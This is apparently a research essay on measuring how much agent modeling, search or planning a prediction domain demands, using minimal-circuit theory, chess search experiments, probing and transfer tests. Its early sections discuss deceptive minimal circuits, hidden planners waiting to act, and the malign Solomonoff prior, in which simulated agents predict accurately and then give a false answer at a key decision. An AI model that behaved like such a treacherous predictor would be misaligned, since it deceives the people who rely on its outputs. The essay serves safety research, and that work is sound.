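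In the discussion that followed, Christiano agreed that any theorem would have to exclude problems that already have goal-seeking built into them. One such problem is to run any computer program and report each step. If the input is a program that simulates a human mind, even the smallest circuit for this task will simulate a goal-seeking mind. If Christiano's intuition is right about the remaining problems, the smallest circuit for predicting a fluid would contain no goal-seeker, while the smallest circuit for predicting a conversation might. A developer could then use this criterion to separate the two domains.

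*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) challenges the intuition that the smallest circuit for a task won't be deceptive. Its example is a task made up of thousands of smaller ones, each of which is to label a new picture given some labeled ones. A circuit could store the answers, but storage grows with every task added, so with enough tasks the circuit would be smaller if it included a learning algorithm that trains a small model for each task and then runs it. The fastest learning algorithm doesn't necessarily produce the fastest or safest model. If it produces a deceptive model on even one of the tasks, the smallest circuit for the combined task will behave deceptively on that one.

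The argument assumes that learning is the most efficient way to solve some set of tasks and that this learning goes wrong on at least one of them. One commenter pointed out that the formal proof doesn't use the idea of learning. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The reverse is trivially true, so the proof establishes that two open problems are equivalent without solving either.

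Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn a good policy when it could have that policy built in. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write down the answer, but the smallest circuit isn't limited to what people know how to write. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where nothing seems likely to be faster than moving downhill step by step. This is a good reason to think that some efficient predictors would have to contain an optimizer, but a weaker reason to expect deception, since moving downhill on a given function doesn't require a hidden goal.

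### Whether a planner inside a predictor would act

Even if the best predictor of human behavior contains a planner, the planner might be harmless. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter examine the claim that a good imitator of humans must be able to plan how to achieve goals, and would therefore find that the best way to achieve almost any goal is to take control of humanity. They answer that a planner takes a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns only a plan. If the imitator is predicting someone who wants to manufacture computers, its planner might produce a list of emails to send. The imitator uses this list only to predict what the person will type, so nobody sends the emails on it.

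Cohen and Hutter also argue against the idea that a hidden planner could survive training by imitating humans until it sees a chance to act. During training, the planner's only useful contribution would be to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates humans. Since "a rock could do that", gradient descent would tend to replace the planner with something simpler or more useful. This argument resembles Christiano's intuition about small circuits, but it relies on how training changes a network rather than on the network's size. They say it isn't conclusive.

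If they are right, the presence of an optimizer in the best predictor is by itself only weak evidence of danger. But their argument covers models trained purely to imitate, not models that developers later train with rewards. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expected the planning machinery to take over the outputs during that later training. A developer who intends to add reward training therefore still has a reason to care whether the domain puts a planner in the model.

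### Why unlimited computation might make every domain dangerous

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out an argument, originally Christiano's, which implies that with enough computing power, even a predictor of physics could be influenced by agents. The argument concerns predictors that use the Solomonoff prior, a universal prior that gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could run such a predictor, but researchers often treat it as the ideal that practical predictors approximate.

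The prior penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time, so a very short program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years. Xu estimates that the rules of a simple universe, a starting state that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading out data could fit into about 16 bytes. The inhabitants might realize that a predictor somewhere is running their universe as one of its programs, and that what they write in certain places counts as a prediction about someone else's world. They could simulate that world, make accurate predictions so that the predictor gives their program more weight, and then give a false answer when an important decision depends on it.

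The shortest program for making a prediction can be one that goes through another universe, even though predicting directly sounds much simpler. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this version is to use one command that runs ordinary Python. If the modified version had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass it.

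Whether the inhabitants would win this contest depends on whether their explanation of the dataset takes fewer bits than the ordinary one. The ordinary explanation has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe someone recorded the data. Specifying the location could take many bits because most places are empty space or the insides of stars. The inhabitants would only simulate places where someone makes important decisions, so their explanation needs fewer bits for the location, but it needs extra bits to describe their own universe. Nobody has calculated the two totals well enough to say which is larger.

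Cohen and Hutter think that a program that simulates a civilization would lose to a simpler one that makes the predictions directly. If it helps to consider only worlds where important decisions take place, the simpler program can make that restriction itself and get the same savings. They add that if the explanation involving a simulated civilization really were simpler, people should also believe it about their own lives and conclude that some distant intelligence is producing everything they see.

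Another reply is that data should eventually expose the false predictor. If the shortest program that gives the correct probabilities μ for the data x is K bits long, the Solomonoff mixture M includes it with weight 2^(−K). It follows that

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x)

and so the mixture's total loss is at most K bits more than that of the correct program, however long the dataset is. If K is a million, the average excess over a billion predictions is at most 0.001 bits. The guarantee has a weakness, though. A false answer that gives the truth a probability of only 1 in 1,000 costs about 10 bits, so the bound leaves room for up to 100,000 of them. People can protect themselves if they find out soon afterwards that an answer was wrong, because the programs responsible then lose weight. They can't do this for a decision they make only once. The guarantee also fails if the world responds to the predictor's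 own answers.

If the argument holds, it applies to physics as much as to conversation, because a simulated civilization could report the velocities in a fluid as easily as the words of a chat. The best predictor would contain agents in every domain, so the criterion couldn't rank domains. At most, the inhabitants might prefer to interfere with predictions that affect important decisions, but which predictions those are would depend on how people use a dataset, not on what it contains.

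Practical predictors are probably in less danger. Hubinger points out that the argument relies on a limit no computer can reach, and that realistic approximations could be completely fine. A network that makes each prediction in 50 steps can't simulate a universe. It therefore makes sense for a domain score to leave out the case of unlimited computation.

### A test based on when search starts to pay

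A researcher can test the theoretical criterion experimentally with a fixed computing budget, though nobody has validated the procedure proposed here. The researcher trains predictors of equal size on the same domain and lets some of them search before they answer, by generating several candidate answers, tracing their consequences and scoring the results. The others get the same amount of extra computing in another form, such as averaging their predictions over slightly altered copies of the input. Without this control, search could appear useful just because it adds computing.

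The researcher then increases the computing budget and records the accuracy above which predictors with search outperform those without it. Suppose the predictors without search reach accuracies of 50%, 60% and 65% with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing, and those with search reach 40%, 60% and 75%. Search gives an advantage above 60%. If the domain's target accuracy is 55%, its search demand is zero, and if the target is 70%, the predictor needs search or a much larger budget.

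Chess is the best historical case. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues cited it as a game that the best programs could play well only with a built-in search. They thought a straightforward network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play as well. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play without a built-in search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it evaluated each legal move once and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without considering the opponent's replies.

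The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. But adding search to the same network still helped a great deal. The chess program AlphaZero was rated 1,992 when it used only its network's evaluations and 2,470 when it also ran 400 simulated continuations per move. Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, rose from 2,418 to 2,858, a 440-point difference that corresponds to an expected score of about 93%. In the same tournament, the 270-million-parameter network was rated 2,299, while the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data was rated 2,711. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't say whether a larger network would close that gap.

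Their network still depended on search, because Stockfish had searched for the equivalent of 8,864 days to label the data. Most of the computation therefore took place before training rather than during play. The toy model has the same trade-off, since training can either tune the responses in advance or build a search that runs later. Choosing the best of all legal moves is also a search in Vendrov's sense, although only one move deep.

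Better networks have since raised the level that a program can reach without a deeper search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed around the geometry of the chessboard and trained on games that Leela had played against itself. The network reached a rating of 2,374 when it named a move directly, using less than a fiftieth of the computing that the older network needed to reach 2,299. When it evaluated every legal move instead, its rating rose to 2,466, but it used about 20 times as much computing. That rating is almost the same as AlphaZero's with search in the earlier tournament, although comparisons across tournaments are only approximate. The point at which search becomes worthwhile therefore depends on the design of the network, so it needs a date, as the target accuracy does.

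Search still helps at much higher levels. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured one network of 6.32 million parameters with five different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches raise the rating more than all the rest combined, but the rating keeps rising after that. A researcher could plot the effect of search this way, but it isn't a complete version of the proposed test, because the rows use very different amounts of computing and Braun didn't give the network without search an equal amount of computing in another form.

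Ratings also depend heavily on the opponents, and the network built by Ruoss and colleagues did much better against humans than against other programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the network's rating against humans beside a rating of 3,652 for Stockfish, but the two ratings are on different scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of search.

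The choice of accuracy measure can hide the benefit of search. The network without search solved 95.4% of chess puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, although AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) found that training on a fixed set of positions can improve a network's tactics while sharply reducing its strength over whole games. A researcher who used puzzles to set the target accuracy might conclude that chess needs no search.

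A domain score needs a measure of how well a model predicts the moves in a record, which neither puzzles nor ratings provide. Search has made little difference to how well models predict moves in games between people. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network with 355 million parameters to predict the moves of online players. It was right 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with an average of 50 simulated continuations per move. Monroe and colleagues later reached 57.1% without search, using a network less than a quarter of the size.

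A stronger search doesn't automatically produce a better model of a weaker player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested versions of Stockfish with limited search depth as models of human players. The stronger versions predicted almost all players, including beginners, better than the weaker ones did, but none of them modeled human play accurately. A predictor needs information about which moves people notice and which mistakes they make.

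Human chess records are thus closer to Nim than to games between strong programs. They are full of agents, but predicting them at the accuracies researchers have reached so far takes little search. Higher accuracies could require more, since people do think ahead. Because human and computer games differ in this way, whoever assembles the chess records for the reference datasets should score the two separately.

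Outside chess, the test will be easiest to run where a program can check or score the candidates, as a proof checker can for formal proofs and an energy calculation can for folded chains. Search should start to help early in both, although neither involves agents. It should never help with fluid simulations if the network has learned the equations well. Conversation is the hardest case because the only obvious way to score a candidate reply is by how likely a person is to say it.

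If adding search doesn't improve a network's predictions, the domain may not require search, or the network may already be searching within its own layers. Ruoss and colleagues found that deeper networks did better, up to about 16 layers, even with the same number of parameters. Extra layers would let a network work through a sequence of moves, but they also help with many calculations unrelated to search. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network, so the second explanation is plausible, and comparing accuracies can't rule it out.

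## Probing trained models for representations of agents

Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, on a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to check more directly whether it plans or tracks someone's goals. For a network that predicts chess moves, they might train a probe to identify the move a player plans to make next.

### What a good predictor should represent

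There is a theoretical reason to expect such properties inside a good predictor. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each move. An observer who sees only the letters predicts best by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating it after every letter. If the row η holds the current probabilities, and the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state while emitting the letter x, the new probabilities are

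η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Shai and colleagues call η a belief state. It is the predictor's own uncertainty about the process, not a belief that the predictor attributes to anyone.

Researchers trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on letters generated by a process with three hidden states. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states and fitted the map to the mismatched pairs, it sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

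The network also represented more information than predicting the next letter requires. In another process, some belief states lead to the same prediction for the next letter but to different predictions further ahead, and the network represented these states differently. The distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched the distances between next-letter predictions (R² = 0.31).

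If the hidden state of a process includes an agent's goal, a good predictor should therefore represent how likely each goal is. Consider a mouse that wants either cheese or water, with equal probability, and goes to the dish it wants 80% of the time. An experimenter swaps the two dishes at random between trials. On the first trial the cheese is on the left and the mouse goes left. The probability that it wants cheese is now

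(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

On the second trial the cheese is on the right. The predictor should give the mouse a 68% chance of going right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If it goes right, the probability that it wants cheese rises to 94%, and if it visits the water on the third trial, that probability falls back to 80%. A researcher could compute these numbers for thousands of simulated mice and test whether a probe can recover them from the network. Counting left and right turns wouldn't be enough to produce these numbers, because after two trials the mouse has turned once each way.

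Even a perfect probe would leave some doubt about what the network represents. The odds that the mouse wants cheese are 4^(cheese visits − water visits), so a network that tracks only the difference in visits has exactly the same information about the goal as one that represents it. Putting the cheese behind a wall is one way to distinguish them. A network that represents the goal and has learned how mice get around walls should predict a detour, which can't be predicted from the difference in visits alone.

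The theory applies to hidden states of any kind. The process with the fractal has no agents in it, so finding belief states in a network is evidence of agent modeling only if the beliefs are about an agent. The networks were also small and the processes simple. A network trained on real data may predict much less accurately than the best possible predictor, and it could then reach its level of accuracy without representing a goal that matters only at higher accuracy.

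### The procedure and its controls

A researcher could probe a scientific domain in five steps:

1. Train a model of the domain, or obtain one, and check that it reaches the target accuracy.
2. Choose a label for each example, such as an entity's goal, its belief or its next planned step.
3. Record the model's activations and fit a probe that predicts the label from them, keeping some examples aside for testing.
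4. Fit the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the model, to shuffled labels and to the raw input.
5. Change the representation that the probe found, and check whether the model's predictions change in the way the label implies.

The comparisons in step 4 rule out different mistakes. An untrained network still passes on some information about its input, so a probe that does equally well there has found nothing that the model learned. Shuffled labels show how well the probe can do when there is nothing to find. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The best kind of probe was right 88% of the time, but only 28% when trained on random labels. A probe on the raw input shows whether the label was easy to work out without the model.

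A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. The best-known study of this problem used Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input is only a list of moves, yet probes could recover the whole board from its activations. These probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that similar probes failed on an untrained network, which makes this less likely. Even if the model did compute the board, it might not have used it to predict moves. To test this, the researchers edited the model's internal board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

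A researcher can intervene on a network by setting an activation to zero, replacing it with the activation from a different input (activation patching), or adding a vector that pushes it in a chosen direction (steering). Any of these can damage the network in ways unrelated to the property being studied. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning in a chess model, argues that one type of intervention is weak evidence by itself, and it uses six types.

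Interventions could also produce a score for a domain, though nobody has validated this proposal. Suppose a network predicts chess moves with a loss of 2.0 bits per move. Removing the directions that encode the player's plan raises the loss to 2.5 bits, while removing random directions of the same size raises it to 2.1. The plan representation then reduces this network's loss by about 0.4 bits per move. The domain may demand less agent modeling than this figure suggests, because a network trained without those directions might predict the moves another way. Retraining the network while suppressing the representation would be a better test, but it takes much more compute.

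### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is meant to be a positive control, and probes do find planning there. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, without the search that normally runs on top of it. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, because looking ahead is most likely to matter in those positions.

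Their probe predicted the landing square of the third move in the best line of play, which is the player's next move after the opponent replies. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could also replace one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the third move's landing square in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from patching any of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle averaged 0.55.

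Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to longer puzzles and found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, where the probe's accuracy was low but still better than on an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues had tested only a single line of play, and Cruz found evidence that the network also considers alternatives. When he disturbed the squares that mattered for one of two good lines, the network often switched to the other.

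The evidence is weaker for the opponent's moves, which are the most interesting part for agent modeling. Cruz's probes found some information about these moves, but disturbing the squares where the opponent would move had no significant direct effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles. They also suggest that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse. So these studies show that the network plans its own moves, but they don't clearly show that it models another player's plans. A network trained to predict human players would be a better test, because the plans it had to model would be someone else's.

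A network can also compute the right answer and then output a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads off, at each layer, the move Leela would choose if its computation stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not at the end. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

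The later layers seem to override the solution because they are biased toward safe moves, and most of these solutions sacrifice a piece. When the network was steered to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. The training objective doesn't explain the errors, since the search that produces Leela's training data would have put 93% of its weight on the correct move. A probe alone would have detected planning in all of these positions without showing that the plan failed to determine the output. This is a good reason to score a domain by how much an intervention changes the predictions rather than by the probe's accuracy.

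### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied almost exactly the procedure above to a network that had learned the game by trial and error. The label for each square was the direction in which the network would next push a box off it, if it ever did. The probes had only 160 parameters and did far better than probes given the raw board.

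The probe's output, mapped over the whole board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends and changed when a problem arose. They also improved when the network had to wait five steps before moving, which suggests that the network was working out a plan rather than recalling a habit.

To check that the plan controlled behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's vectors to the network's activations to make it plan the long route. In the last layer, this succeeded 98.8% of the time for the player's path and 80.6% for a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size.

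It took longer to establish whether this counts as search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found strong evidence that such a network represents a plan, but very limited evidence that it compares alternatives. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced part of the algorithm in the network's weights. Certain groups of activations, called path channels, store the future path, each for one direction of movement. The weights between them extend the path one square at a time. Negative values at obstacles travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. Erasing the long-term memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the share of levels solved by about 41%, while erasing that of the 37 channels without a path role cut it by about 11%.

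The Sokoban results are the most complete demonstration that the procedure can find an optimizer inside a network. But that network learned from rewards to play the game itself, and the game has no other agent to model. The results therefore don't show that a network trained only to predict a Sokoban player's moves would also contain an optimizer. A fairly easy test would be to train a second network on records of the first one's games and probe it in the same way.

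### Beliefs in language models

Human conversation is the other positive control, and researchers studying it have mostly looked for representations of beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either in Noor's sight or out of it. The study trained linear probes on the attention heads (the components that move information between words) of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Probes on many heads could identify what was really in the jug. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

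Steering the model along a direction the probes had found raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, while steering along a random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%, so the intervention worked partly by making the model more likely to answer that the character was mistaken.

Newer studies suggest that much of this machinery isn't specific to beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found one set of activations that holds a color, and a second that determines whether a question is about Anna's belief or about reality. Changing the stored color affected answers about belief and reality roughly equally. Decoding "blue" from the first set therefore shows only that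 the model has stored a color. The evidence that the model separates Anna's belief from reality is in the second set.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) goes further by comparing a belief task with matching tasks that don't require tracking anyone's beliefs. In the belief task, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and doesn't see it move to Juniper Lane. In the second task, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the picture shows it. The third is a Python program in which a variable either keeps an old copy of a list or follows the list as it changes. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads detected a mismatch with the current state in all three tasks. Across all the heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for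 code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs.

The representations were even partly interchangeable. A steering direction derived from photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one derived from beliefs did. The belief direction transferred less well to code, where it had only 36% of the code direction's effect.

A probe for false beliefs could therefore give a positive result on Python programs, even though programs have no beliefs. Anyone using such a probe to score domains should include outdated photographs and copied variables as negative controls, and count only the signal above what these controls produce. This also matters for the STEM AI proposal, because if models track beliefs with general machinery for comparing a record with the present state, a model trained only on code might develop most of that machinery without reading about people. Sahin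 and colleagues caution that they used simple stories and studied only two models, and that circuits specific to beliefs may also exist.

Language models also plan some of their own text. Researchers found representations of a rhyming word in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model began the line that would end with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that suppressing the planned word, or injecting a different one, changed the line. The planning spans a few words, and these results don't show whether the model learned to plan by modeling poets.

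### Features in protein, genome and physics models

Researchers studying science models have mostly used sparse autoencoders instead of probes with chosen labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers don't need to decide in advance what to look for, but they have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

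*InterPLM* (2024) applied the method to a small protein language model, ESM-2-8M. It expanded the 320 neurons in each of the model's six layers into more than 10,000 features, which matched biological concepts far more often than single neurons did. Changing a feature at one position in a protein changed the model's predictions at other positions, so the model was using at least some of these features. In Evo 2, a much larger model trained on DNA, researchers have found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The viral feature indicates only that viral DNA is present, so it isn't evidence that the model represents the virus as having goals, even though a virus may look like an agent in some datasets.

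*PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to satisfy known physical equations. On 12 equations, it found features that follow shock waves, moving fronts and solitons, which are waves that keep their shape. Removing these features changed the solution where those structures were. Networks that had failed to learn their equation lacked these features and relied on features that only tracked coordinates. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026), a case study of a general model of fluids and other continuous materials, cites related work on gene models, on a weather model and on steering physical concepts inside another physics model.

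In all of these studies, researchers looked for biological or physical concepts, and none of the features described here represents a goal, a belief or a plan. This is only weak evidence that physics and protein sequences demand little agent modeling, because the researchers weren't looking for agents. A feature representing something like a goal could easily have been left unexplained. It is unclear whether anyone has searched a protein, genome or physics model specifically for agent-like features.

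A probe for fitness would probably succeed on a protein model, but this wouldn't show that the model represents proteins as having goals, because selection can look like choice even when there is no agent.

### Missing labels, hidden features and small models

For many datasets, nobody knows the right labels. A tracking collar records where a wolf went but not whether it was hunting or looking for a mate. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by using the network's later moves as the label for its present plan. The same method could be misleading in physics. A network that accurately predicts the flight of a ball may well represent where the ball will land, and a probe for that location would then succeed even though the ball has no plan.

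Obstacles can help separate a plan from a forecast. If something blocks a wolf's path to its den, the wolf will probably go around it and still reach the den, while a ball that hits a wall ends up somewhere else. The researcher could add an obstacle to the input and check whether the network predicts the same destination by a different route. This requires a network that can handle obstacles, so it won't work for every dataset.

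Probes can also miss information that is present in an unexpected form. In *Reasoning Theater*, the probe that reached 88% could combine activations from many positions in the text. A linear probe that couldn't do this reached only 32%, barely better than chance, so a researcher who tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the model hadn't settled on an answer. In one of the processes that Shai and colleagues studied, the belief states were visible only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers. A failed probe therefore never proves that a representation is absent. A more flexible probe finds more, but it is also more likely to compute the label itself.

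The most practical difficulty is that this measure needs a trained model, so a developer who wants to know whether a domain is safe to train on would first have to train on it. A small model is cheaper and safer to train but may give the wrong answer. Steele and colleagues found that three language models with about 3 billion parameters couldn't reliably work out a character's belief from what the character had seen, while three with about 7 billion could. A researcher who probed only the smaller models might have concluded that the text demands no such ability. Even probing models of several sizes might give little warning of an ability that appears this suddenly.

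### Whether networks have goals that a probe could find

Some researchers have tried to detect goal-directedness in general, rather than a particular plan or belief. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) reasoned that a system rewarded in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one rewarded everywhere. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token of each solution, and others from a single random token. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their activations. On copies trained with a different set of problems, the classifier still ranked the models in the right order, placing copies that had learned from ten tokens between the other two kinds.

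It is doubtful that this classifier detects goals. A model that learns from one token per solution also gets much less feedback, and the classifier may be detecting that difference instead. Predicting a random token doesn't obviously require planning either. Xu and Rivera describe their language-model results as preliminary.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. One of their arguments is that the same goal can take very different forms in different systems, or even within one, so there may be no common pattern for a probe to find. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a second classifier could identify the task from a network's weights. It did no better than chance.

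This experiment does less to undermine the studies above than it might seem, because the classifier was given raw weights from many separate networks, whereas the Leela and Sokoban probes read the activations of one network at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar path channels in four other independently trained networks, so networks don't always represent the same goal differently, at least when they share a design and a task. The objection is stronger against comparisons between domains. A network trained on animal tracks and one trained on conversation may represent goals so differently that a probe built for one is useless on the other, and the researcher would have to build and check a new probe for every domain.

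Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse could be looking for cheese while representing only "something yellow", and a probe for cheese would then find nothing even though the mouse reliably gets the cheese. They also cite research in which mice represented their progress through a task without having to represent the goal itself. For a network that predicts mice, "cheese" could therefore be the wrong label to probe for, and it would make sense to try "something yellow" and "halfway there" before concluding that the network doesn't model the mouse at all.

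## Testing whether training on a domain improves strategic tasks

Researchers can test models from every domain on the same strategic tasks, whereas a probe built for one domain may be useless in another. If predicting a domain requires a model to infer what agents want, a model trained on that domain should then learn bargaining or poker with less training than one trained from scratch. Transfer experiments measure this difference, though researchers have so far run them for other purposes.

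### Setting up the comparison

The researcher trains a separate network on each domain, such as each of the nine reference datasets, using the same design, amount of data and computing budget for each. The researcher leaves one more network untrained, with its random starting weights. The researcher then fine-tunes all the networks on examples of the strategic tasks and records how many examples each one needs to reach a target accuracy.

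A network trained only on fluid velocities can't process a question in English, so the tasks have to be symbolic. For bargaining, the input could be a list of numbers for what each side values, followed by the offers so far. Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, needs only a few symbols. The network could also predict an opponent's next move in repeated rock-paper-scissors. A false-belief question could be a sequence of grids in which an object moves while one character is out of sight.

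Each network needs new input and output layers because the symbols differ from those in its first dataset. The researcher can freeze the layers in between, which tests what the network already computes, or let them change, which also tests what becomes useful after some adjustment.

### Effective data transferred

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measures the value of pretraining in units of data. The effective data transferred is the amount of extra data on the target task that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the pretrained one. If a model trained from scratch needs 10 million bargaining examples to reach the target accuracy and the pretrained one needs 2 million, the effective data transferred is 8 million examples, and pretraining has reduced the need for bargaining data fivefold.

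Hernandez and colleagues pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the pretraining was worth roughly a thousand times as much Python as the model had received. As long as Python was scarce, a simple formula described the results:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters. For English and Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, β stayed the same but α fell to 0.096. Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how close the first dataset is to the second, with smaller values meaning closer.

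The formula implies that the saving shrinks as fine-tuning data becomes plentiful. With ten times as much Python data, the ratio of D_T to D_F falls by a factor of about 6.6. Pretraining on English even hurt small models that had a lot of Python data, as if it had fixed their weights in a poor configuration, so their effective data transferred was negative.

If a fresh model never reaches the pretrained model's accuracy, however much data it gets, the measure gives no finite value for transfer. A researcher could then compare the two models' test losses after training on the same amount of data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) takes this approach.

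It isn't known whether the formula would hold for strategic tasks. Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and only models that learn by predicting the next token, whereas programs usually learn poker by playing it.

### Correcting for general ability

A fivefold saving doesn't show that a domain taught the network anything about agents. Any rich dataset can teach it to copy symbols, remember earlier ones and apply several rules in order, and these skills help with almost any task. The researcher therefore has to repeat the experiment on tasks that resemble the strategic ones but involve no agents.

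| Strategic task | Matched task without an agent |
|---|---|
| Bargain with a seller who conceals the lowest acceptable price | Find the hidden threshold of a machine that accepts or rejects numbers |
| Play Kuhn poker against someone who may bluff | Bet on cards from a shuffled deck |
| Predict an opponent who adapts in rock-paper-scissors | Predict an equally irregular sequence from a fixed formula |
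| Say where a character who missed the move will look | Say where an outdated photograph shows the object |

Suppose that pretraining on a domain gives a fivefold saving on the strategic tasks and a fourfold saving on the matched ones. The excess is 5/4, or 1.25. An excess of 1 would mean that the domain helped equally with both kinds of task, and so probably taught only general skills.

The correction uses ratios because raw amounts of data depend on how hard a task is. If a matched task takes 100 million examples from scratch and 25 million after pretraining, pretraining saves 75 million examples. That is far more than the 8 million saved for bargaining, even though pretraining cuts the data needed for the matched task only fourfold.

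An excess of 1.25 from a single experiment would be hard to trust. It combines four measurements, and if each varies by 10% between training runs, the excess varies by about 20%. The researcher would need about 16 runs of each kind to reduce this to 5%. The amount of fine-tuning data can also distort the result. Under the formula for English and Python, a fivefold saving shrinks to fourfold if the fine-tuning dataset is 42% larger, so an excess of 1.25 could appear only because the matched tasks took more examples to learn. Comparing the savings at several dataset sizes would show whether this had happened.

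### Transfer from data with no agents in it

Cellular automata show how much a network can gain from data without agents. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off. The cells have no goals, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. Of the 256 possible rules, some soon make all the cells identical, others produce repeating or random-looking patterns, and a few create complicated structures that move and collide.

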